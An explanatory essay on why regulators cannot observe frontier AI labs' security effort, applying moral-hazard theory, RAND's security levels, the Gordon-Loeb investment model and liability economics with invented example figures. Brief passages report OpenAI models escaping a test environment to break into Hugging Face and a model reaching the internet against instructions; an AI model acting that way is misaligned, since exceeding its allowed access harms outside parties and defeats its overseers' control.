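# Unobservable Security Effort at AI Labs: The Hidden-Action Problem for Regulators

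## What a regulator cannot see about a lab's security

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, each decide how much effort to put into protecting those models from theft and sabotage. When a lab does too little, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision. A regulator acting for those people would like the lab to do more, but cannot see how much it is doing now. Economists call this a hidden-action problem, or moral hazard. Their usual example is car insurance, where a fully covered driver has less reason to take care and the insurer cannot see how carefully they drive.

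Economists call the party that wants something done the principal, and the party that does it, and knows more about it, the agent. Here the regulator is the principal and the lab is the agent. The regulator wants security effort, which is the money, staff time and care that a lab puts into preventing and detecting breaches, and the inconvenience it accepts to do so. A breach is unauthorised access to the lab's weights, code or systems, whether or not anyone notices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same problem without the economics. It says that outsiders bear the risks of a lab's systems but have little ability to scrutinise them, and that many labs invest substantially in safety and security but the details remain opaque to outsiders.

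### What a lab protects, and from whom

A lab's most valuable asset is its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids the expense of training. To run the model, the thief needs computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the weights. Once the thief can run the model, the lab can neither restrict nor monitor its use.

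Weights run to terabytes, so a lab can keep them on a few guarded servers and watch for large transfers. Training code and the know-how behind it are harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a good technique is compact enough to leak through a conversation, a conference talk or a glance at somebody's screen. A lab also has to protect its internal systems (chat channels, code repositories and test environments), because an intruder can use them to reach or alter everything else.

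The people who want a lab's secrets range from hobbyists to intelligence services, and some already work at the lab. A Reuters investigation, published by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, mentions two recent criminal cases. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. RAND counted 38 ways an attacker might get a model's weights, including unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. One of the cheaper tools is a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

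A lab whose weights are stolen loses its investment and some of its lead. Others may lose more, such as the victims of cyberattacks that the thief carries out with the model. Damage to people other than the lab is the external loss, and much smaller breaches already cause it. Criminals broke into the AI infrastructure firm Fireworks twice in October 2026 and took billing records and datasets (Greig 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The workplace-software company Notion then announced that the breaches had affected some of its own customers.

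In July, OpenAI's models got out of the test environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. Nobody had broken into OpenAI, so this was not a breach of the lab in the sense above, but a weakness in the lab's controls still harmed another company. Harm to outsiders is a common reason for regulating security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reports that the overseers it studied in high-risk American industries had acted in the belief that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

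### RAND's five security levels

RAND ranks defences by the attackers they can probably stop. A system at security level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs. SL2 stops most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers who make only a moderate effort. SL3 stops criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, the kind they can run more than a hundred times a year. SL5 stops most of the handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. Specialists have since begun to set out the requirements in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

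The security level that labs have reached is "not publicly stated anywhere", according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, who could offer only a personal estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter Attack Surface AI, puts the labs at roughly SL3, which is also one author's judgement. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* quotes Anthropic's claim to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends levels from about SL2 to about SL4 for increasingly dangerous models, but the commentator at AI Lab Watch found no details that would make the plans credible. Any of these claims may be correct, but outsiders have nothing to check them against.

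Full access would not solve the problem either. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

### Three things the regulator does not know

"The regulator cannot see the lab's security" runs together three kinds of ignorance, and they call for different remedies.

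One problem is hidden action, meaning that the regulator cannot observe what the lab does. In an access review, for example, a manager periodically checks that everybody who can reach a sensitive system still needs to. The manager can question each name on the list or approve the whole list in a minute, and the signed form looks the same either way. The Reuters investigation describes a similar case. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (isolated environments) in which researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified those tools, and the changes were not always tested for security problems. OpenAI responded that it now conducts regular reviews. Both statements can be true, since the first is about the past and the second about the present, but neither shows how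 thorough the reviews are.

The regulator also faces a problem of hidden type, or adverse selection, which means it does not know what the lab is like, for instance whether its security team is any good. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that labs have been recruiting from American intelligence agencies to counter state espionage, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA. This looks sensible, because RAND's benchmarks from SL3 upwards call for staff with direct experience of state-backed attackers. A regulator can count these recruits, but it cannot tell from their careers whether they will do well at a company whose researchers expect to discuss everything with everyone. Hidden type differs from hidden action in practice because a penalty can make a lab try harder but cannot by itself improve the ability of a weak team.

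The remaining gap is the hidden outcome: a regulator cannot see whether somebody has copied the weights, because copying leaves the originals on the server. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats, which are typically state-backed groups, stay inside a system for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, told an interviewer he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both. That is one insider's impression, and nobody has confirmed it. A lab's denial would not settle much either, because the lab would see no alarms whether there had been no theft or an undetected one.

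This makes the regulator worse off than the motor insurer, who cannot watch the driving but does at least hear about the crash.

### The part of effort that outsiders can count

An outsider can in principle observe some of a lab's security effort, including its budget, headcount, reorganisations and certificates (a certificate is a third party's statement that the lab has met a published standard). One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 the OpenAI executive in charge of securing its internal systems moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure. If the source is right, that is a large commitment of a kind that a regulator could verify from staff records.

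Other parts of a lab's security effort leave little or no evidence for a regulator to see. Attention doesn't show up in spending, since a team that reads its alerts closely draws the same salaries as one that clicks through them. A lab may well track how quickly it patches software, but that record sits in its own logs, and a budget figure would not reveal a missed patch. Patching speed can matter a great deal. RAND recalls that the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, for which a patch had been available for more than two years.

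Refused exceptions are even harder to observe. Suppose a senior researcher wants to copy the weights somewhere more convenient to meet a deadline, and the security officer says no. The refusal leaves no record. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes a security team with the power to put security ahead of what others in the organisation want. A regulator cannot confirm that power from an organisation chart and would have to be there when a deadline was close.

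The largest burden of security may be the inconvenience a lab tolerates, which never appears under "security" in its accounts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the upper security levels to involve isolated rooms, strict compartments for information, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens; others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Such measures slow research. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that with competition so tense AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, the labs are holding back on the part of security effort that outsiders cannot measure.

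The visible part of a lab's security effort may not be even a rough proxy for the whole, because the two need not rise and fall together. RAND stresses that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, since the attacker needs only one way in. Invented figures can illustrate this. If an intruder can try three independent routes in a year, with a 1% chance of success through software flaws, 1% through stolen passwords and 40% through a bribed employee, the chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.60), or about 41%. A lab that spends heavily to halve the risks from software and passwords lowers this by less than one percentage point, while halving the risk from bribery lowers it to about 22%. A regulator who sees only the budget knows how much the lab spent but can't tell whether the money went to the gap. A lab that knows what the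 regulator counts also has a reason to shift its effort there.

A lab's management probably often lacks the full picture of its security too. Managers cannot fully observe their engineers' work, just as the regulator cannot fully observe the lab's, and an engineer who alters a test environment without a security check is unlikely to tell the board. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September 2026, which suggests that the companies were still finding out what had happened on their own systems.

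A lab may also stay silent about security problems it knows about. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had taken security worries to top leaders and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with rivals. When a lab discloses an incident late, it is hard to tell from outside whether it didn't yet know or preferred not to say. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion the week before OpenAI publicly identified its own models as responsible. In another incident, an OpenAI model got onto the internet against instructions and posted its test results publicly, and Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* puts the delay before OpenAI disclosed it at ten weeks or more. A regulator that questions management may get an evasive answer, or a sincere one that is wrong.

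### Two hard cases

A lab might spend heavily on security and buy the monitoring software that everybody recommends, but have nobody reading the alerts. By the definition above, its effort is high in money and low in care. A second lab might have the same budget and software, and staff who read every alert conscientiously but lack the skill to tell an intrusion from noise. Its effort is high, and its problem is hidden type. The two labs quite possibly suffer the same breaches. A fine might make the first lab more attentive, but the second is already trying and needs different people.

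A breach by a foreign intelligence service is weak evidence that a lab was careless, because such a service can break into careful labs too. In 2024, RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. A careless lab can also have a clean record because no state has attacked it.

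In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had got into the lab's internal systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days and failed, and its AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that the intruders did not reach source code or model weights.

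The published facts fit two readings of this incident. One is that Anthropic was careful and its important defences held. Alex Stamos, the head of information security at the AI company Cognition, was more critical. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's reporting, he called the finding serious, saw a gap in how Anthropic deals with outside software vendors, and thought the company could have done better. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the consequences for national security. Outsiders cannot tell which reading is right because they did not see how much effort Anthropic had put into vendor security before anyone attacked.

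A regulator would like to base fines on a lab's security effort, but it can only base them on what it observes. A lab that weighs only its own costs and revenues will therefore increase its effort in response to a fine only to the extent that more effort makes the fine less likely. If the fine depends on the security budget, the lab can spend the money without taking care. If it depends on discovered breaches, care affects the lab's chance of being fined, but so do the attacker's skill, luck and whether anyone notices the breach. Neither spending nor outcomes reveal effort, so the regulator still has to find something observable on which to base a reward or penalty.

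## How much security a lab buys for itself

A lab would protect its models to some extent even without a regulator, because a breach costs the lab money. The regulator has to make up the difference between the effort a lab makes for its own sake and the effort it would make if it also counted the harm to everyone else. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents a model of ordinary firms that economists can use as a starting point for estimating that difference.

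### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb consider a firm with one information set to protect, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. Farrow (2016), in *Integrating Cyber Losses into the Standard Microeconomics of the Consumer and Firm*, also counts algorithms and intellectual property as information sets, so a model's weights fit the description. Somebody attacks the set during the period with probability t. If the firm adds nothing to its existing defences, an attack succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability. A successful attack costs the firm λ. Gordon and Loeb assume the firm cannot influence who attacks it, so they hold t fixed and define L = tλ. A firm that spends nothing extra therefore expects to lose vL.

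The firm chooses z, its extra spending on security. The breach probability function S(z, v) gives the chance that an attack succeeds once the firm has spent z. Gordon and Loeb place these conditions on it:

- S(z, 0) = 0. A system that nobody can break into stays that way whatever the firm spends.
- S(0, v) = v. Without extra spending, the chance of a breach is simply the vulnerability.
- S falls as z rises, but each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. Enough spending brings S as close to zero as the firm likes, though never all the way.

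Their example of perfect security is a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which would be no use to its owner either.

The firm's expected net benefit from spending z is (v − S(z, v))L − z, the reduction in its expected loss minus the cost. The first-order condition for maximizing this benefit is −S_z(z, v) × L = 1, where S_z is the rate at which S changes as z rises. The firm therefore keeps spending until the last dollar lowers its expected loss by one dollar.

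To get further one needs a formula for S. Gordon and Loeb try two classes:

- Class I: S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β
- Class II: S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1)

In both classes a larger α means that a dollar buys more security, and in class I a larger β does too.

In class II, the same spending protects a nearly defenceless system much less than a moderately vulnerable one. Spending that makes αz equal to 10 cuts a vulnerability of 0.5 to about 0.0005, but cuts a vulnerability of 0.99 only to about 0.90. A nearly defenceless system may therefore not be worth protecting, and Gordon and Loeb conclude that a firm may do better to concentrate on vulnerabilities in the middle of the range than on the highest ones. A regulator who can see only a lab's budget therefore can't tell whether a low budget means that the lab is already secure or that it has judged its systems too vulnerable to be worth protecting.

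### The 37% ceiling

For both classes, Gordon and Loeb found that the best z never exceeds vL/e, where e is about 2.718. The firm should therefore never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss, and in most cases it should spend much less.

The result extends beyond these two formulas. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, credit Baryshnikov and Lelarge with separate proofs that it holds whenever S is log-convex in z. Log-convexity means that, as spending rises, each extra dollar cuts the breach chance by the same percentage as the one before or a smaller one.

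Let r be the fraction by which one more dollar cuts S at the firm's best level of spending. The first-order condition is then r × S × L = 1. Under log-convexity, each earlier dollar cut S by at least the fraction r, so S is at most v × e^(−rz). Substituting this bound into the first-order condition and multiplying by z gives z ≤ vL × (rz × e^(−rz)). The expression in brackets has the form x × e^(−x), which has a maximum of 1/e at x = 1, so z is at most vL/e.

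Without log-convexity, the best spending can exceed the ceiling. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson considers a threat that a firm can remove entirely by spending an amount b. Spending a smaller amount z lowers the breach chance from v to v(1 − z/b)^k. With k just above 2, the best spending is close to 50% of the expected loss, and Willemson shows how to adjust the curve to meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions. Without their requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous, k can approach 1 and the best spending approaches 100%. With k near 1, every dollar buys about the same reduction until the threat is gone, so if removing the threat costs slightly less than the expected loss, the firm should pay for all of it.

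Hausken (2006), in *Returns to information security investment*, had already exceeded the ceiling using other curves, including a logistic one, on which early spending achieves little and later spending a lot. Willemson objects that these examples depart considerably from the original model. The objection is fair mathematically but matters less for labs, since some of their defences probably do follow something like the logistic curve. For example, a sealed facility for model weights protects very little while one of its doors is still open.

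### What a stolen model costs its owner

Gordon and Loeb suggest measuring λ by the profits a firm loses on current and future sales. If someone copies a lab's weights, this loss can be small, because the lab still has its model and can keep selling it.

The lab's loss from a stolen model depends largely on what the thief does with it. A rival that sells cheap access to the copy will take some of the lab's customers. An intelligence service that uses the copy to break into other countries' computers may not lose the lab any sales. If nobody notices the theft, the lab isn't embarrassed either. Some breaches hurt the lab directly, for instance when an intruder sabotages its systems or steals the research ideas that keep it ahead. But where the main danger is misuse of a copied model, most of the harm is external loss, which the lab has no financial reason to take into account.

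### An invented lab

A numerical example makes the size of the resulting gap easier to grasp. The lab and all its figures are invented.

Somebody tries to steal the lab's weights every year. With its existing defences, the lab has a 20% chance of a breach in any year, so v = 0.2. Its breach probability function belongs to class I:

S = v / (0.1z + 1)

Here z is the lab's additional security effort in millions of dollars a year, including the dollar value of the inconvenience it accepts. The first $10 million halves the chance of a breach from 20% to 10%. Halving it again takes another $20 million, and a third halving takes $40 million more. A breach costs the lab $2 billion and everybody else $18 billion.

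A lab that counts only its own loss solves (0.1z + 1)² = 0.1 × 0.2 × 2,000 = 40, which gives z of about $53 million and a breach chance of 3.2% a year. If it counted the full $20 billion loss, the right-hand side would be 400, and the lab would spend $190 million and face a breach chance of 1% a year. The $190 million is the social optimum, the spending that minimises the sum of security costs and everyone's expected losses. That sum is about $686 million a year at the lab's own choice and $390 million at the social optimum.

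Raising its security spending from $53 million to $190 million would leave the lab about $94 million a year worse off, even after counting the reduction in its own expected losses, while outsiders' expected losses would fall by about $389 million. Stopping at $53 million is rational for the lab, and not especially careless, because at that point spending another million dollars would reduce its own expected losses by only one million, out of a total reduction of ten million for the lab and outsiders combined.

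The gap would exist even if everyone could see the lab's effort, but a regulator who could see it might require the missing $137 million worth of effort. In principle, a fine that made the lab bear the external loss would also close the gap, and so would inspections that could verify the effort.

Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou added external losses to the original model in 2015. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a less mathematical guide to the model, explains that they combined the firm's own loss and the external loss into one social loss. They found that external losses raise socially optimal spending by at most 37% of the expected external loss. For the example lab, this limit is $1.3 billion, nearly ten times the actual increase in optimal spending of $137 million.

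The 37% describes how far the ceiling rises, but the optimum can rise faster from a low base. If a breach cost the example lab only $50 million, the lab would spend nothing extra. Adding an external loss of $5 million would justify spending about $490,000, which is 49% of the expected external loss of $1 million.

The example also shows why nobody should use the 37% ceiling as a budget. The lab's own expected loss before any extra spending is $400 million, and its best choice is to spend 13% of that. When β is 1, as here, the best choice cannot exceed 25%. A lab that spent 37%, or $147 million, would spend almost three times its own best amount and still fall short of the social optimum. If a regulator ordered the lab to spend 37% of everybody's expected loss, the bill would be about $1.5 billion a year, far more than the extra safety is worth.

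### Uncertain inputs

*Investing in Cybersecurity* suggests that firms estimate L and v by sorting their information sets into rough bands. In its example, an imaginary maker of household appliances uses five bands of value, from $20 million to $100 million, and four bands of vulnerability. The firm then increases spending by $1 million at a time until the next million would no longer pay for itself.

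A lab can copy the procedure, but it has much less evidence for its estimates. An appliance maker can look at what breaches have cost similar firms, whereas the worst theft of model weights may not have happened yet, or may have happened without anyone noticing. The shape of S is also a guess, and Willemson sees no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's classes describes any real system.

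Recalculating the example with different inputs gives some idea of how much this matters.

| Change to the example | Lab's choice | Breach chance | Social optimum | Breach chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $53 million | 3.2% | $190 million | 1.0% |
| v is 0.1 | $35 million | 2.2% | $131 million | 0.7% |
| v is 0.4 | $79 million | 4.5% | $273 million | 1.4% |
| Spending is half as effective (α is 0.05) | $69 million | 4.5% | $263 million | 1.4% |
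| External loss is $98 billion | $53 million | 3.2% | $437 million | 0.4% |

The amounts vary widely, so a regulator who wanted to prescribe a budget would need good estimates of v and α. The ratio between the two breach chances varies less. In the first four rows, the lab runs about 3.2 times the socially optimal risk, because the total loss is 10 times the lab's own and 3.2 is the square root of 10. With a class II function, the ratio would be 10. A regulator who knew only that outsiders bear nine-tenths of the loss could therefore infer that the lab was running between 3 and 10 times the socially optimal risk, provided one of the two classes is roughly correct and the lab spends something on security.

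A harder problem is that Gordon and Loeb assume a risk-neutral decision-maker, one that treats a 1% chance of losing $20 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $200 million. They warn that this assumption becomes unrealistic for catastrophic losses, and say they did not intend the model for such losses or for national assets. The external loss from a stolen frontier model could well be catastrophic. If society would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, $190 million is too little.

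### Attackers who respond

In the Gordon-Loeb model, attackers try equally hard whatever the firm does. In Ebel and Mitra's version, each attempt costs the attacker c, success brings a gain G, and the attacker makes as many attempts as are worth the money. Better defences at first lead the attacker to make more attempts, because success now takes more of them. Past a certain point the attacker makes fewer, and it gives up once the chance of success per attempt falls to roughly c/G. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of defences strong enough to make the attacker give up the "price of deterrence".

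The defender's best level of spending can change abruptly. Depending on the numbers, it may be enough to deter the attacker fully, something less, or nothing. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, the attacker gains $100,000 from a breach, the defender loses the same amount, and each attempt costs $10,000. The defender should pay for full deterrence if the initial vulnerability is below about 0.8, and spend nothing if it is higher. Ebel and Mitra find that the best spending can approach the entire potential loss, and that the Gordon-Loeb model generally underestimates how much a defender needs to spend.

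How much a lab spends on security depends heavily on who is attacking. Suppose the example lab's function gives the chance of a breach per attempt instead of per year, and a criminal group values the weights at $1 billion and pays $10 million for each attempt. Deterring the group would cost the lab about $191 million. If the lab spent only $53 million, the group would keep trying until its chance of success reached 69%, so deterrence is worth the price even to a lab that counts only its own $2 billion loss. The social optimum is also $191 million, so the lab's own choice matches it.

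If the attacker is instead an intelligence service that values the weights at $10 billion and pays $2 million per attempt, deterrence would cost the lab about $10 billion. Society, with $20 billion at stake, would want the lab to pay, but the lab would do better to spend nothing extra and accept an almost certain loss of $2 billion. These figures are also invented, and real intelligence services do not weigh costs against gains so neatly. Still, the examples suggest that labs have good reasons of their own to keep criminals out, and that the shortfall in security spending is likely to be worst against states.

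Attacks also tend to come in bursts, for example after somebody discovers a flaw in widely used software. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models this with a process in which each attack temporarily makes further attacks more likely. Its hypothetical organisation faces about 60 attacks a year and loses $10,000 per breach. The organisation can adjust its spending as attacks arrive, and its defences lose value with age.

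Callegaro and colleagues report that when attacks cluster more strongly, the optimal security spending is substantially higher. But by their own formula, the setting with less clustering also has about half as many attacks in the long run, roughly 33 a year against 68. When they hold the average number of attacks equal, the best spending is only slightly higher for clustered attacks than for unclustered ones. A spending plan that reacts to each attack beats the best constant budget by up to 15%, but it beats a plan based on the correct average by only 0.04% to 0.6% when the organisation starts with no extra security. Underestimating the average leads to a larger loss, about 8% to 11% in their example.

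Knowing how often capable attackers try to break in is therefore probably more important to a lab than reacting quickly to each attempt. That frequency is hard to estimate when the most capable attackers are also the hardest to notice. Weight theft also differs from the small, repeated losses in this model because the first successful copy can cause most of the damage.

### Racing between labs

Competition between labs can raise or lower security effort. The more obvious effect is to lower it, because security delays a lab's work and competition makes those delays more expensive. Suppose each dollar of security effort also costs the example lab three dollars in lost progress, for a total of four dollars. The lab would then cut its effort from $53 million to about $22 million, and its yearly chance of a breach would double to 6.3%.

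A lab loses more from this delay than society does, because some of what the lab loses by falling behind goes to its competitors. This widens the gap that external loss already creates.

On the other hand, a more valuable lead gives the lab more reason to protect it. If racing made the lab's own loss from a theft four times as large, this would cancel the higher price of security, and the lab would go back to spending $53 million on security. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the thief. A lab that fears a competitor will want to guard its lead, while one that fears an intelligence service with no interest in selling the model has less reason to slow down for security.

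### What customers will pay for

Customers could in principle supply some of the missing incentive, because a lab that protects them better can charge them more. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this incentive for the safety of an AI model's behaviour. A provider sells access to its model to several competing firms, which bear the cost when the model misbehaves. One example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The formula for these costs is mathematically the same as Gordon and Loeb's class I.

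In this analysis, the provider invests in safety because a safer model is worth more to firms and they pay higher fees for it, even though accidents cause the provider no direct loss. Its investment benefits every firm that uses the model, so its reward grows with the number of customers. It may still invest less than would maximise the industry's total profit, because bargaining over fees gives it only part of the value it creates. The firms would collectively gain by paying for more safety, but each negotiates separately.

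Something similar should happen with security. Business customers care whether a lab leaks their data because leaks harm them, as the Fireworks breaches harmed Notion's customers. Suppose $2 billion of the example lab's external loss falls on its customers, and the lab can recover half the value of any protection it gives them. It would then act as though a breach cost it $3 billion instead of $2 billion. Its spending would rise from $53 million to about $67 million, still far below $190 million.

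The remaining $16 billion falls on people who buy nothing from the lab and so have no fee to raise or withhold. Tsoy's model does not cover them. It deals with everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks, and its main welfare measure leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers.

In Tsoy's model, the provider chooses its safety investment first, and the firms then negotiate fees knowing what it chose. But a lab's customers usually cannot see its security effort any better than a regulator can. If they cannot tell a careful lab from a careless one, they have no reason to pay the careful lab more, so even the extra $14 million in the example depends on the lab finding a way to prove what it has done.

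## Why penalties after a breach give weak incentives

A regulator that cannot see a lab's security effort could instead charge the lab for the harm its breaches cause. If the example lab had to pay outsiders $18 billion after every breach, it would bear the whole loss and spend the socially optimal $190 million a year on security, without anyone having to measure its effort. The charge would also give the lab a reason to read its alerts and refuse risky exceptions, because both lower the chance of a breach.

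Harris and Raviv (1979) proved a general version of this argument, showing that a principal gains nothing from monitoring the actions of a risk-neutral agent, because the agent can bear the consequences of whatever it does. Penalties after a breach also leave security decisions to the lab, which knows its systems better than a regulator does and is therefore better placed to decide whether to spend the next million dollars on guards or on software.

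The conditions are hard to meet, though. Every breach must be discovered and traced to the lab, the lab must have enough money to pay, and the law must allow a penalty that large.

### Breaches that nobody notices

If the authorities notice, trace and penalise only one breach in ten, the detection probability q is 0.1, and a charge of $18 billion costs the lab an average of $1.8 billion per breach. The example lab would then spend $77 million on security and face a 2.3% chance of a breach each year, compared with $53 million and 3.2% with no penalty.

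The usual remedy is a larger fine. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) argued that the cost of penalties to an offender should equal the harm done at the margin. A risk-neutral offender treats a fine F imposed with probability q as a cost of qF, so the fine must be h/q to match a harm h. For the example lab, this is $18 billion divided by 0.1, or $180 billion. Facing that fine, the lab would again spend $190 million.

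In the simplest version of Becker's model, society does best to catch very few offenders and fine them very heavily. This is because a fine only moves money from one party to another, while catching offenders takes up the time of police and courts.

To set such a fine, a regulator needs to know q, which is hard to estimate because unnoticed breaches are missing from any count. Suppose the regulator believes q is 0.1 and sets the fine at $180 billion. If q is actually 0.05, the example lab will spend $138 million on security. If q is actually 0.2, it will spend $266 million, which is more than the extra safety is worth.

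There is better evidence on how long intrusions go unnoticed than on how many do. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the cases the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases the median was 122 days. Some intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives lasting access to network devices, stayed for nearly 400 days. Organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, the record of how it got in is gone. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody found, so the true times are probably longer.

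Harm is also hard to trace to a lab. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, points out that a party may escape a lawsuit because its victims are widely dispersed or cannot tell where the harm came from. If criminals use an AI model to steal a hospital's records, the hospital is unlikely to learn which model they used, let alone whether they stole the model. If somebody notices half of all model thefts, investigators trace half of those to a particular lab, and 40% of the traced cases end in a penalty, then q is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, so the figure in the example is not especially pessimistic.

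### Fines larger than a lab can pay

A party that cannot pay everything it owes is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might face a $100,000 liability. They can lose no more than $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how much care they take.

Shavell's 1983 model combines this problem with imperfect detection. A risk-neutral party chooses its level of care x to minimise

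x + p(x) × q × min{h, y}

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, h is the harm it would do, and q is the chance that the party faces a lawsuit afterwards. The party's assets are y, and min{h, y} is the smaller of h and y. If q is 1 and the assets cover the harm, the formula gives the full cost to society, and the party takes the right amount of care. Otherwise the party acts as though the harm were only q × min{h, y} and takes too little care.

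A party still takes more care as the possible harm grows, but only until the harm equals the value of its assets. If the example lab could pay at most $20 billion, it would treat a fine of $180 billion as a fine of $20 billion. It would spend $79 million on security and accept a 2.2% chance of a breach. The threat of a larger fine would not make the lab take more care, even if it later built a far more dangerous model.

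Trout (2025) wrote in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that it was extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would fail to pay a $20 billion liability, but entirely plausible that many start-ups would fail to pay it. Trout works for an AI insurance company.

Those estimates use company finances from mid-2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* that the company hoped to raise money at nearly five times that valuation. A fine of $180 billion would be about 13% of that target valuation, so the largest independent labs may no longer be judgment-proof even for very large sums. But a valuation reflects what investors will pay for a share of future profits, and it could fall sharply in the week a company lost its weights and was fined.

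Trout also argues that limited assets are not the main problem with labs' incentives. The simple model includes only what a company owns today, not the future profits it would lose in bankruptcy. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover a major accident. On this view, other pressures matter more. A start-up that has promised investors rapid growth may fear falling behind its rivals more than a rare lawsuit. The government might also rescue a lab it considered vital to the economy or national security.

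Founders may also be overconfident, which weakens penalties even if every breach is detected and every fine is paid in full. If the example lab believed its chance of a breach was half the true figure, it would respond to a charge for the full harm by spending $131 million on security instead of $190 million. Larger fines correct for this only if the regulator knows how overconfident the lab is.

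Shavell used the 1983 model to compare liability with a rule that requires the same level of care from everyone. The regulator does not know how much harm each party could do, so it sets the rule to suit the average party. Safer parties then take too much care and more dangerous ones too little. Liability avoids that mistake because each party responds to its own risk, but the response is too weak. Shavell proved that the rule does better if q or y is low enough, or if the parties are sufficiently alike.

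Suppose two labs like the example lab can both pay in full, but a breach would cost outsiders $8 billion at one and $28 billion at the other. A rule that required each to spend $190 million would waste an average of $14 million per lab each year, compared with the ideal spending for each. Liability for the full harm with a q of 0.1 would waste about $140 million, ten times as much. Liability wastes less than the rule only when q exceeds roughly 0.54.

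This comparison favours the rule because Shavell assumes that the regulator can make everyone comply. A rule about hidden effort may achieve much less, but the general direction of the argument still seems right for labs. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. A lab's greater knowledge of the risk favours liability, while possible insolvency and undetected theft favour regulation.

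### Fining only the careless

A regulator can get the same effort with a much smaller fine if it spares labs that were careful. Suppose it sets the standard at $190 million of effort and fines a lab after a detected breach only if the lab fell short. Meeting the standard would cost the example lab $210 million a year, including $20 million in its own expected losses. If the lab fell short, it would do best to spend about $100 million on effort. With q at 0.1, a fine of $40.5 billion would raise the total expected cost of falling short to the same $210 million, so any larger fine would make the lab comply.

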